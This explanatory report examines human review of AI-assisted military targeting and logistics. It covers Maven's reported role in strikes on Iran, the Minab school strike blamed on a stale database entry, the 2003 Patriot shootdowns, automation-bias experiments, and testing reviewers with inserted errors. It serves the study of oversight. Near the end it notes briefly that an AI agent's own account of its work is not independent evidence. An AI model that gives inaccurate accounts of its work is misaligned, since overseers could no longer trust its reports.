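Military staffs often divide targeting into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the decisions that need a person fall between finding something and firing at it. Suppose rockets have hit the road the colonel's convoys use, and software suggests that the enemy keeps them in a warehouse in a nearby town. The table follows the warehouse through the process:

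| Step | What AI can do | What a person must be able to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Combine radar, images and intercepted messages, and flag the warehouse | Which reports led to the warehouse, and how old each one is |
| Identification | Match trucks in an image to known rocket carriers | The original image and its date, and a source the software did not use |
| Check against protected sites | Compare the location with a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and similar places | When someone last updated the list for this town |
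| Estimate of civilian harm | Model the blast and the number of people nearby | The assumed use of each building and who is there at that hour |
| Legal advice | Summarise the file and find the relevant rules | Whether the evidence shows a military target without the AI's output |
| Approval | Rank the target and propose a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | That the earlier checks took place, and that there is time to refuse or wait |
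| Assessment afterwards | Compare images from before and after | What the building was and who was inside |

In an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, a hypothetical commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI system at 2.47 am. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and the screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. Even if that score is accurate, about 6 in 100 such recommendations are wrong. These scores usually measure how closely a site resembles the examples the model learned from, so the score might not fall if the enemy moved its rockets out last week and a clinic moved in.

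A mistake in identification also distorts the later steps. If the file describes the warehouse as a rocket store, the software may base its casualty estimate on a few guards rather than forty patients. That estimate would be badly wrong even if the arithmetic were perfect, so the reviewer needs to see the assumption about who is at risk as well as the total.

The Cove proposes checks for commanders who must decide quickly. The legal officer would ask five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and ending with what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and a flag for the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Above a set level of risk, a second officer would also have to agree.

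These habits are sensible, but the proposed flags cover data of unknown origin, data from a partner and recently updated models, not the age of the data. An operator could read out all four items correctly for a building that nobody had looked at for seven years, so the date of the last observation should be a fifth item.

Assessment after a strike has a similar weakness. Staff naturally ask whether the weapon hit its aim point, and a strike on a wrongly identified building can pass that test.

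### What Maven did in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform on which Transportation Command built its apps, puts many of these steps on one screen. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Deputy Secretary of Defense made it a program of record in March 2026, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans. Harper (2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September.

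Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained at a Palantir conference in March how American forces had used Maven against Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a shared picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

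Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Center for a New American Security's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) put the total for the war at more than 13,000 by mid-April. Maven reportedly ran with Anthropic's Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

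In the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the moderator noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, had confirmed the use of AI but said that humans make the final decisions to strike. His statement places a human in the loop at the approval step but leaves open how much of each target file that person could check.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Human Rights Watch verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and reviewed about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years for *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026). The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Images from 2013 show the two in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school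 had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Reuters concluded in a visual investigation, republished as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, that at least one American Tomahawk missile appeared to have hit the cluster of buildings. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 180, most of them children. This public evidence establishes that the strike destroyed a working school next to a military base and points strongly to the United States, but it cannot show how the school became a target.

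That part of the account comes from press reports citing officials, most of them unnamed. In March, The New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, a classification that Just Security traces to the years when the site belonged to the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst's 2019 note that identified the school but was stored in a tool not linked to the target database. Staff had reviewed the site several times without updating its entry, and the imagery was seven years old.

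In a September investigation, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review who described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

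Six months earlier, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different explanation from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that humans had made the mistake and that AI or a web search might have caught it. The two accounts could both be true, since people could have left the wrong label in the database and Maven could then have passed it on to others who trusted the result. To apportion the blame, investigators would need to know whether anyone skipped a check because the software had nominated the site.

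Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). By November it was promoting its targeting software with a focus on civilian protection (TIME, 2026, *Palantir's New Pitch*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). His uncertainty is plausible because the California court found that Anthropic has no access to the models the Pentagon has deployed.

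The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May Cooper described the investigation as "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), and in July lawmakers demanded the release of the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). President Trump said around that time that he had not read the report, adding, "I don't think it was us" (Associated Press, carried by Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026).

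### One target every 86 seconds

A single team that reviewed 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel for the same 24 hours would have about 29 minutes for each, but neither figure measures how much review took place.

Both figures are calculated as if all of the review happened on the day of the strikes. American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years, and they reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If 800 of the 1,000 targets were ready beforehand and each needed only a ten-minute recheck, the rechecks would take 133 of the 480 hours that twenty teams have in a day. That would leave an hour and 44 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. If the teams skipped the rechecks, each new target would get almost two and a half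 hours.

The number of targets may also differ from the number of decisions. Satellite images of Minab showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. Military staff could count these as seven targets, or as one base that a commander approved once.

The records of each target would provide better evidence. They could show when someone last compared the entry with a new image, how long reviewers had the file open, and what they changed. The number of rejections would also help. If staff rejected 300 of 1,300 nominations, somebody was probably exercising judgement, but 1,000 approvals out of 1,000 would need explaining. The Pentagon would have to keep these records, and in October the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed briefing that would cover how it retains AI-related documents (Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations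 questioned by House duo*).

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described heavy reliance in Gaza on target lists generated by an AI system called Lavender, with some approvals reportedly taking about twenty seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and that the published figures were baseless. The Cove argues that the approval procedure was either inadequate for the pace of targeting, if the reporting is right, or too poorly documented to withstand independent review, if the military is right.

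### How an old record passes every check

Several people can check a target and all miss the same error if their checks depend on one outdated record. For example, a building may have become a school years ago but still be listed as a naval barracks in the target database. The software nominates it because it matches the database. An image analyst sees a building of the right shape in the right place. The building is missing from the no-strike list because nobody has recorded it as a school, and the harm estimate assumes the occupants are sailors. The lawyer reads a consistent file, and the commander sees that everyone before her has approved it. It is not public how each step went at Minab.

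Adding more reviewers does little to catch a targeting error if they all rely on the same information. Five people who each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing that a building is a school would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if all five read the same target entry and nothing in it suggests a school, they will all miss it every time.

Age alone can produce many such entries. If 1 per cent of military buildings passed into civilian use each year, about 68 of every 1,000 targets last verified seven years ago would now be civilian, compared with about 5 of every 1,000 verified six months ago. The real rate is unknown and surely varies, but the difference in this example comes entirely from the time since verification, however carefully the commander reads the file on the night.

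The oldest entries are also likely to be the least important. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Analysts had little reason to revisit a naval compound in Minab until a large opening attack made Iran's navy a high priority. By then, they could not update all of the information before the strikes began, according to a CNN report summarised by The New Arab.

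A commander can deal with a backlog of unchecked targets by striking fewer targets. If 150 of 1,000 targets have had no recent check, she can leave them off the first day's list, or knowingly accept the risk for the few that cannot wait. She can do either only if the software shows the date when somebody last looked at each place, because a routine review that changes nothing can make an old entry look recent.

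Software could help find the bad entries. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. The added work seems manageable. If the comparison flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took 20 minutes to resolve, the work would use 33 of the twenty teams' 480 hours. The enemy could label a missile base as a school on a public map, so a flag should delay a strike, not cancel it. But the school in Minab had a website for years, and a search for it would have given the reviewers a source independent of the database.

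### The argument over speed

Faster targeting can save lives on both sides. A mobile rocket launcher may stay in one place for fifteen minutes, so a force that needs an hour to approve a strike will hit an empty field or another vehicle. Software can also compare more images and reports than a tired analyst can, and suggest a smaller weapon or a time when the street is empty. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the Iran operation was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. Stanley's claims concern military effect. To show that AI spared civilians, the Pentagon would have to publish how often AI-assisted strikes harmed them and compare that rate with earlier campaigns.

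In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. Lawfare compares that strike with Minab and argues that the Defense Department's choices are at fault, whether or not AI was involved. On that view, removing the software would not update the old database or add the missing check.

How long people spend judging each target depends largely on how a force uses the time AI saves. Suppose a team without AI needs an hour to assemble each target file and 30 minutes to judge it. Twenty teams working around the clock can handle 320 targets a day. If AI cuts assembly to six minutes, the same teams can spend 84 minutes judging each of those 320 targets, or keep judgement at 30 minutes and handle 800. To reach 1,000, they have to cut judgement to about 23 minutes. The commander who sets the daily number of targets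 therefore determines how much time reviewers have for each one.

Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot then cite a lack of time as a reason for skipping legally required precautions. The argument is strong when the force chose the pace, as the side that starts a war largely does, but weaker when the enemy has set the pace and rockets are already landing on a base.

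The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the U.S. House of Representatives, held a hearing on these questions in Washington on 16 September. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over software that recommends targets or weapons that select their own, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing presented the critics' case more fully than the response to it.

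Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, would let AI inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but never make them. In his October essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that people's intent is hard to judge, and he does not expect more data or computing power to change that. This is a serious argument about street fighting, but it does not fit Minab well, because the reviewers' problem there was not judging intent but not knowing that the building was a school, which they could have learned online.

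The arrangement Ramos recommends for ground combat was probably in place for this missile strike too. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, which matches Cooper's account of how his command works. Ramos's mistake in 2009 may be the better guide to what went wrong, because his sources all agreed before he authorised fire on the wrong location. An officer who approves targets needs at least one source that could contradict the others, and enough time to consult it.

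CSIS would tighten the rules by treating targeting software itself as a weapon, which would settle whether Directive 3000.09 covers it. But its definition applies only to software that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Software that needs an officer to approve each strike falls outside the definition, even if the officer has 86 seconds to decide and is relying on a seven-year-old image.

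## Testing whether the human check works

An approval in the log does not show whether the officer read the recommendation or what the officer would have done if the software had been wrong.

Counting approvals does not help much, because a perfect review and one that catches no errors can leave the same total in the log. Suppose the major approves 198 of 200 fuel diversions. If the two he rejected were the only wrong ones, his review was perfect. If those two were good and eight others were wrong, he approved all eight errors and made two more.

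Repetition can also make approval meaningless. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a medical treatment machine that often halted with unhelpful error messages. Its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

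Testing whether a reviewer is exercising judgement requires mixing outputs known to be wrong with outputs known to be right and checking whether the reviewer can tell them apart. The U.S. Army learned in combat how its Patriot crews handled wrong outputs.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence missile system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put these shootdowns at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the campaign.

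The first aircraft was a British Tornado, on 22 March. Its friend-or-foe transponder failed, and Patriot's software classified the jet as a missile homing in on radar. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) also blamed the software's broad criteria for that kind of missile, and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the US Army trained crews to engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures.

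Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so units kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, explains how this arrangement failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode the order caused a launch. The missile flew towards the nonexistent target, and its seeker found a Navy F-18 instead.

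People took part in both shootdowns. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and the operator, who was the human in the loop, confirmed the wrong track.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called for more operator involvement and control. That would help only if operators understood their controls. The officer who readied the launchers was already involved, but either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. A rehearsal with one false track would probably have exposed the problem.

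### Who follows wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each decision. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice and made it right or wrong at random.

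People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more, while greater knowledge may make them more careful. But some of the advice was right, so how often people changed their answers shows how much they relied on the AI and is only indirect evidence of error.

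Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did measure errors. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval: 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

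This result is encouraging for those who worry that soldiers will simply obey machines. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. The researchers adjusted for this, but the civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The test also did not reproduce the exhaustion or fear of attack that soldiers can face in operations.

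The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the advice matched the answer a person had already given, so the person was right to keep that answer. They are therefore poor evidence that officers reject nearly half of the correct advice they receive.

People sometimes go against a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a crew rejecting the system's output, while CSET says the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, a clearer display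 would have helped them more than greater trust in the system.

### Whether people improve on the machine

A reviewer can also make good outputs worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

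The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 per cent of the time, an AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored only 55, and the two together scored 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, the major's review is most useful where he has knowledge the software lacks.

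Newer AI has not removed the shortfall, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested the problem might be fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October with experiments on generative AI only. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from 171 comparisons, since most of the 420 papers did not test the AI by itself. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a weak guide to how any particular headquarters would perform.

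The closest recent military evidence comes from the U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments, in which personnel and AI tools worked on battle-management problems. In the first, people with AI aids could handle twice as many problems, and the Air Force rated machine errors as on par with human ones, according to Breaking Defense. In the second, AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while a human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the third included personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans, which took about 19 minutes each time.

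These results weaken the usual case for human review, that people catch what machines get wrong. A planner whose own plans fail half the time may not be good at finding the three bad plans in a machine's hundred. But the comparison tested writing plans, and checking them can be easier. Someone who could not design a refuelling schedule in 19 minutes might still notice that the tanker arrives an hour late. The DASH results do not show how often reviewers notice such errors, and measuring that requires a different kind of test.

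### A test with inserted errors

A small team from outside the convoy desk writes some wrong recommendations that the software could plausibly produce and slips them into the ordinary queue. One might use a fuel report from two days ago, another might route a loaded tanker over a bridge that cannot bear it, and another might favour the battalion that the colonel ranked second. The officers know that tests take place, but not when or which items are false. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

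A separate control must stop every inserted item before it reaches a driver, whatever the officer decides. If the brigade cannot guarantee that, it should run the test in an exercise, as targeting staff should always do.

The number of inserted errors per day also matters, because officers will soon look harder than they normally would if half of the queue is wrong. An officer who checks 120 recommendations in a shift, of which 4 per cent are wrong, meets about five real errors. Two inserted errors a day would raise the share of wrong items to between 5 and 6 per cent, an increase that is hard to notice. At that pace, inserting 60 errors takes a month.

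The team records how many inserted errors each officer caught, how many correct recommendations the officer rejected, and how long each decision took. It also records the hour of the shift and the length of the queue, because an officer who is careful at 9 a.m. may approve everything at 4 a.m. the next day, or when 60 recommendations arrive in an hour.

Some tests should withhold information. For example, the team could suppress the warning that the western battalion is running low and see whether anyone asks about it. The cadet experiment could not measure failures to notice missing information, because participants only reacted to advice. If an AI agent did the work under review, its own account is not independent evidence, so the team should check the result against the stock record or the truck itself.

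### What the results mean

Suppose the major catches 45 of 60 inserted errors, or 75 per cent. With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his true catch rate runs from about 63 to 84 per cent. If the software errs in 4 per cent of 600 daily recommendations, it makes 24 errors a day. Officers with a 75 per cent catch rate would stop 18 of these and miss 6. They would miss about 9 at the low end of the interval and about 4 at the high end. These figures assume that the brigade has enough officers to check all 600 recommendations.

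The major's catch rate means little unless we also know how many correct recommendations he rejects. An officer who rejected three out of four recommendations at random would also catch 75 per cent of the errors. If the major wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 576 correct recommendations, or about 29 a day, only 18 of his 47 daily rejections are justified.

His review lowered the desk's accuracy. The software alone was right 576 times out of 600, or 96 per cent. He approved 547 correct recommendations and stopped 18 wrong ones, so the desk made the right decision 565 times, or 94 per cent. The review may still be well worth having. If each needless rejection wastes ten minutes, the 29 of them waste about five hours in total, while any of the 18 errors he stopped might have sent fuel to the wrong battalion. Many of the experiments behind the shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found count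 all mistakes equally, but a commander should give more weight to the more harmful ones.

Breaking the results down by type of error is often more useful than the total. The major's 45 catches might look like this:

| Inserted error | Inserted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route the trucks cannot use | 20 | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Plan that conflicts with the colonel's priority | 20 | 17 | 85% | 64–95% |
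| Fuel report two days out of date | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |

He knows the roads and the colonel's plans, but he misses most of the old reports. The same weakness left a school on a target list at Minab. If his screen does not show each report's date, telling him to concentrate won't help much. The staff should add the dates to the screen and repeat the test.

High standards take a lot of testing to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an officer misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors, the team needs about 59 inserted errors with none missed. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of catching all 59 would be:

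0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

An officer who was no better than the standard would have a just under 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If the officer misses one error, the team needs to insert 93 errors in all. Even an officer who just meets the standard lets through about one of the day's 24 errors.

Comparing conditions takes even more inserted errors. The team needs about 150 for rested officers and 150 for tired ones to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that fatigue lowers the catch rate from 75 to 60 per cent. Five officers who each receive two inserted errors a day could provide the 300 in a month, but one officer would need five months. If the officers' results are pooled, however, one careless officer can lower the overall catch rate enough to be mistaken for fatigue across the whole desk.

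The colonel should decide beforehand what result would make her change the arrangement. She should also be careful about punishing low scores, because officers who fear for their careers can raise their catch rate by rejecting more recommendations, good and bad, which will delay convoys.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Improving the software may reduce errors more than any change to the review. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Using AI in Complex Battlespaces* reported that in the second DASH experiment, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Reviewers would have had to catch two-thirds of the errors to do as well.

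But people tend to check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed more wrong advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the brigade's daily errors from 24 to 12, but the officers check less carefully and catch only half of them. Six errors still get through each day, as many as before the update. The staff should therefore repeat the test after a major improvement, when they are least likely to think it necessary.

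Another remedy is to have officers decide before they see the AI's answer. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, and the cadets still switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time. Since nobody saw the advice first, those experiments cannot show how much the order helped. Deciding first also takes longer, because planning a movement by hand takes 20 minutes and checking one takes six. A quicker version would have the major read the fuel reports and write down "north" or "south" before the recommendation appears. He could do this for the most serious diversions and a few others chosen at random.

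The evidence for **showing the AI's uncertainty** is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers view this favourably, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more in real life. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's assurance could sway officers in the same way, so the screen should show information they can check, such as the age of a fuel report.

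Rotation is meant to counter boredom. The general who asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Swapping officers between desks every hour or two might help, and the brigade can test this by comparing catch rates early and late in each turn. Moving officers to new postings makes the check weaker. Hawley complains that Patriot operators leave their jobs before they become truly proficient.

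**Training** helps less if it covers only past mistakes. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. He recommends replacing drills that trainees can learn by rote with hard cases that make them think. Some inserted errors should therefore be of a kind the officers have never seen. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that very short courses may be risky, since people with a little background in AI relied on it most. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train anyone.

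The Tornado inquiry provides the clearest support for protected time, because a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The F-18 case shows that a pause also has to be safe by default. The standby setting gave commanders time to think, but one ambiguous order ended the pause and led to the missile firing. At the convoy desk, a timer that blocks approval for six minutes would be easy to install, but an officer might not use that time to review the recommendation. Limiting the number of recommendations each officer receives is more likely to work. The team can compare catch rates at six minutes per recommendation and at 2.4 minutes, the pace at which two officers could review all 600.

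**Dividing the work** between people and AI has some of the more promising evidence behind it. In the 2026 update, experiments that gave each a separate part of the task had better results, both compared with people alone and compared with whichever of the two did better alone. This finding is exploratory too, and only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried a planned division. For the convoys, the software could check distances, loads and bridge limits, while the major checked whether the plan served the colonel's intent. The inserted errors would show whether the software and the major each caught the errors assigned to them.

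How a service organises the work can matter as much as any single remedy. According to CSET, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have similar automatic functions, but the Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each radar track and warns them that parts of the system can fail. Before 2003, the Army preferred the automatic mode. The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, so scepticism towards the machine is not always enough.

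### Loss of skill

Reviewers' skills can decline while they continue to approve decisions as usual. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Narrow training was probably as much to blame as automation, but the officers' judgement was still supposed to protect friendly pilots.

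In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The crew's actions stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. CSET blames many confusing alerts as well as the pilots' errors, and notes that automation gives pilots fewer chances to fly in difficult conditions. Hawley similarly writes that people who supervise an automated system, and no longer control it directly, are slower to notice that something is wrong and then slower to take over.

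The colonel can measure this if she starts before the software arrives. Each officer plans 20 movements by hand, and experienced planners mark the results. The officers repeat the exercise with new cases every few months. If the major's score drops from 17 good plans to 11, luck could explain part of the drop, but she should give him more practice before relying on his approvals. A full day without the software, as in the jamming exercises, is a good time for this.

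Simulators can help, but Hawley points out that they do not easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. The experiments on current AI do not show how fast skills fade, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not capture how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

The major learned to plan convoys before the software existed, so he may keep catching its errors for years. The lieutenants who replace him may never have planned one by hand. The team should report the share of errors that new arrivals catch separately, because pooling everyone's results would hide any difference while the older officers remain. If the new arrivals' share is much lower, the colonel could have each lieutenant plan convoys by hand for a few months before approving any of the software's plans.

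## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility after a failure

Even an officer who catches most errors will miss some, and one of them may leave a unit without ammunition. Suppose that at 1:10 a.m. the convoy software recommends sending six trucks to collect artillery shells from the eastern depot, where the stock record shows 1,200. The captain on night duty approves the plan in 40 seconds. The trucks arrive before dawn and find the shelves empty. The next depot is four hours away, and by 9 a.m. the guns are out of shells. The colonel has to answer for this to her division commander. She also wants to know who made which mistake, and she can find out only if someone kept the right records.

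### What the log must hold

An investigator needs to see what the captain saw at 1.10 a.m. By the next day, a clerk may have corrected the stock record and the supplier may have updated the model, so the log has to save the details at the time:

| What to record | Entry for the eastern depot | What an investigator can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2; artillery has priority until noon, by order of the colonel | Whether an update or a new priority changed the plan |
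| Inputs and their age | 1,200 shells; last entry 31 hours old | Whether the software used old data |
| Output and alternatives shown | Eastern depot first; northern depot second, an hour further from the guns | Whether the captain had a real choice |
| Layout of the screen | No warning; date of the stock record hidden in a menu | Whether a careful reader would have noticed the problem |
| Who decided, and by what authority | The captain, under the major's written delegation for night shifts | Whether the right person decided |
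| Time taken and workload | Opened at 1.10.05, approved at 1.10.45; 90 recommendations that hour | How long the captain could have spent |
| Reason for approving or overriding | None given | What the captain knew that the software did not |

The log has to save the model's output, because many AI models can give different answers to the same question, and running the model again may not reproduce the original output. An explanation the software generates afterwards is not a good substitute, because even a plausible one may not match how the software produced the plan.

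If the software asks for a reason only when an officer overrides its plan, refusing a plan becomes even more work than approving it. For serious decisions, it would be fairer to ask for a few words either way, such as "phoned depot, stock confirmed".

The Cove proposes a similar record for AI-assisted strikes. Units would send it up the chain of command for a wider review. Such a record would also help with supply software, because a fault that each brigade sees once a month looks random until someone compares the records of ten brigades.

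### Storage, secrecy and lost links

A planning desk needs little storage for its records. At 200 kilobytes each, 600 recommendations a day take up 120 megabytes, or about 44 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Video takes far more space. A supply boat with four cameras, each recording 5 megabits a second, produces 9 gigabytes an hour, or 108 gigabytes on a twelve-hour round trip. Operators could keep the minutes around each alarm or change of course and delete the rest after a few weeks, unless someone reports an incident.

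Secrecy is a harder problem because an enemy who stole the log would learn where the brigade is short of supplies and which roads it uses. The brigade therefore has to protect the log as carefully as its plans, which limits who can investigate a failure. Splitting the log would help. More people could see an index of times, names and version numbers, while stock figures and routes stay on the classified network.

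FitzGerald (2019), in *What the FLO needs to know*, advises Army commanders to keep copies of their property papers both at the office and at home for at least two years after a handover. Nobody should take an ammunition log home, so an office outside the brigade should hold the second copy. This would also protect the captain, because his superiors may have reasons to alter the original.

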